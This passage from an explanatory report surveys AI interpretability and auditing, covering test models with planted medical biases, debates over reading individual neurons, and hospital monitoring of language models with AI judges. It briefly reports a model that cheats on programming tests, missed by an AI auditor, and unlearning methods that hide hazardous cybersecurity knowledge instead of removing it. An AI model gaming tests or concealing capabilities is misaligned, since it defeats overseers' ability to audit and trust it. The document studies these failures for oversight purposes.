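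Wang, Bau and Wallace then built more realistic test models with three medical biases. One model tends to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, another recommends more aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third recommends lower doses for Asian patients. To confirm each bias, they again tested the models directly, using pairs of cases that differ only in sex, age or race. An AI auditor found the biases more easily in models that had stayed closer to the original. A supplier who reports that its audit tools find most planted faults should therefore also have to show that the test models otherwise behave normally.

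### Are individual neurons readable?

A neuron in a neural network combines the numbers it receives and passes on one number. Researchers had largely given up on reading neurons one at a time, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this was mostly a mistake. For example, a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape.

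Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Cammarata estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these outputs have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The figures depend on what counts as one job and whether weak responses are included, and Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

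In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison using GPT-2 XL, the older model from the 2023 project. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. Better tools and a different standard could both have contributed to that increase.

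Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it respond, and tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron responds to two unrelated texts, one mentioning the author of the fourth Gospel and another mentioning a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but it contributes the name "John" in both.

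The critics mostly accept that many neurons are readable but doubt how much this helps. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Nanda also worries that nobody can guarantee a complete picture, because two harmless-looking neurons might be dangerous in combination. An incomplete picture matters a great deal when trying to rule out an unwanted aim, but much less when investigating a known fault.

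Neurons have already proved useful for identifying one kind of risk. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the forgetting methods it tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A tester who only asked the models questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in other models. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained for the purpose.

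Banks have only begun to use such methods. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), a podcast from the trade publication Risk.net, features two Barclays analysts who have a method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. The method requires access to a model's internal computations, which many outside suppliers don't give their customers.

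### Too much to read, again

Explanations can still be long even when the neurons in them are readable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that a language model needs few of its neurons at any moment. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs raised the model's error in predicting text by only 2.9%.

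But the number of neurons that remain grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. At one neuron a second, a person would need 79 hours to read the neurons behind a single token. Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 complaint about long lists of features applies here on a much larger scale.

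AI agents can do much of the work of interpreting neurons. Tigges and colleagues had agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each. Using only the description, another AI model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually unrelated to the neuron's topic. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and had the AI model predict its strong outputs, token by token, from the description. The predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions therefore capture much of what neurons do, but an auditor who relies on them will miss some of it.

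More information can also make an AI auditor worse. In *AuditBench*, the raw output of the internal tools was too long and noisy for the agent to use, so the developers had to filter it several times. The agent also ignored clues. When one tool showed activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed that the model was cheating on programming tests. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which an internal tool had suggested the cause of a fault, and found that an AI model could have guessed every cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

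AI assistance is most trustworthy when it ends in an experiment that a person can check. A CHIVE investigation may involve several hundred replies, but its main result can be as short as "26 of 30 before the change, 1 of 30 after". Anyone with access to the model can repeat the two runs, so a reader doesn't have to trust the agent's account of the cause.

### Monitoring models in use

Tests before release can't show what happens after a supplier updates a model or staff change their prompts. Hospitals traditionally monitor each AI tool separately, for example by tracking how well a sepsis model predicts sepsis. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach doesn't suit language models, because a hospital may use the same one for dozens of tasks. The paper proposes **capability-based monitoring**, which groups tasks by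 the ability they rely on, such as summarising or translating.

In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. Each task occasionally produces text with missing information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital looks at the errors from all three tasks together, it finds that they occur when the input is too long, and it can fix all three tasks by shortening the input.

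A made-up example shows why combining the tasks helps. Suppose each of the three tasks normally produces five incomplete texts a month, and this month each produces nine. A single task would produce nine or more by chance about one month in 15, so nobody would be alarmed. Together, the tasks produced 27 when 15 were expected, and a total at least that high would occur by chance only about once in 300 months.

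Combining tasks can also hide a fault that affects only one of them. If one of three tasks produced 12 incomplete texts in a month and the others produced the usual five each, the first task's count would stand out, because chance alone would produce a count that high in about one month in 180. The total of 22 would stand out much less, because chance would produce a total that high in about one month in 19. A hospital should therefore watch both the separate and the combined figures. Kellogg and colleagues expect that very high-risk uses will still need their own monitoring, along with human oversight.

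The proposal is an argument supported by an imagined case, and it has no results from a hospital yet. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of capabilities or agreed thresholds for raising an alarm. They also point out that someone must have the job of diagnosing and correcting any decline that is found. Staff who have stopped practising a task may be unable to take over when the hospital switches the model off.

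People can't read every output, so Kellogg and colleagues suggest two levels of checking. A second AI model, the judge, screens the outputs, and people review those it flags. Suppose the first model writes 10,000 summaries and 100 contain a serious error. If the judge catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good summaries, people have to read 585 summaries instead of 10,000, but 10 errors remain among the 9,415 that nobody reads. If people also checked a random 300 of those, they would still have about a 72% chance of finding none of the 10. Kellogg and colleagues therefore want hospitals to test the judge, and to keep testing it. One way is to give it summaries with known errors, much as a bank might add predictions it knows are wrong to a loan officer's caseload.
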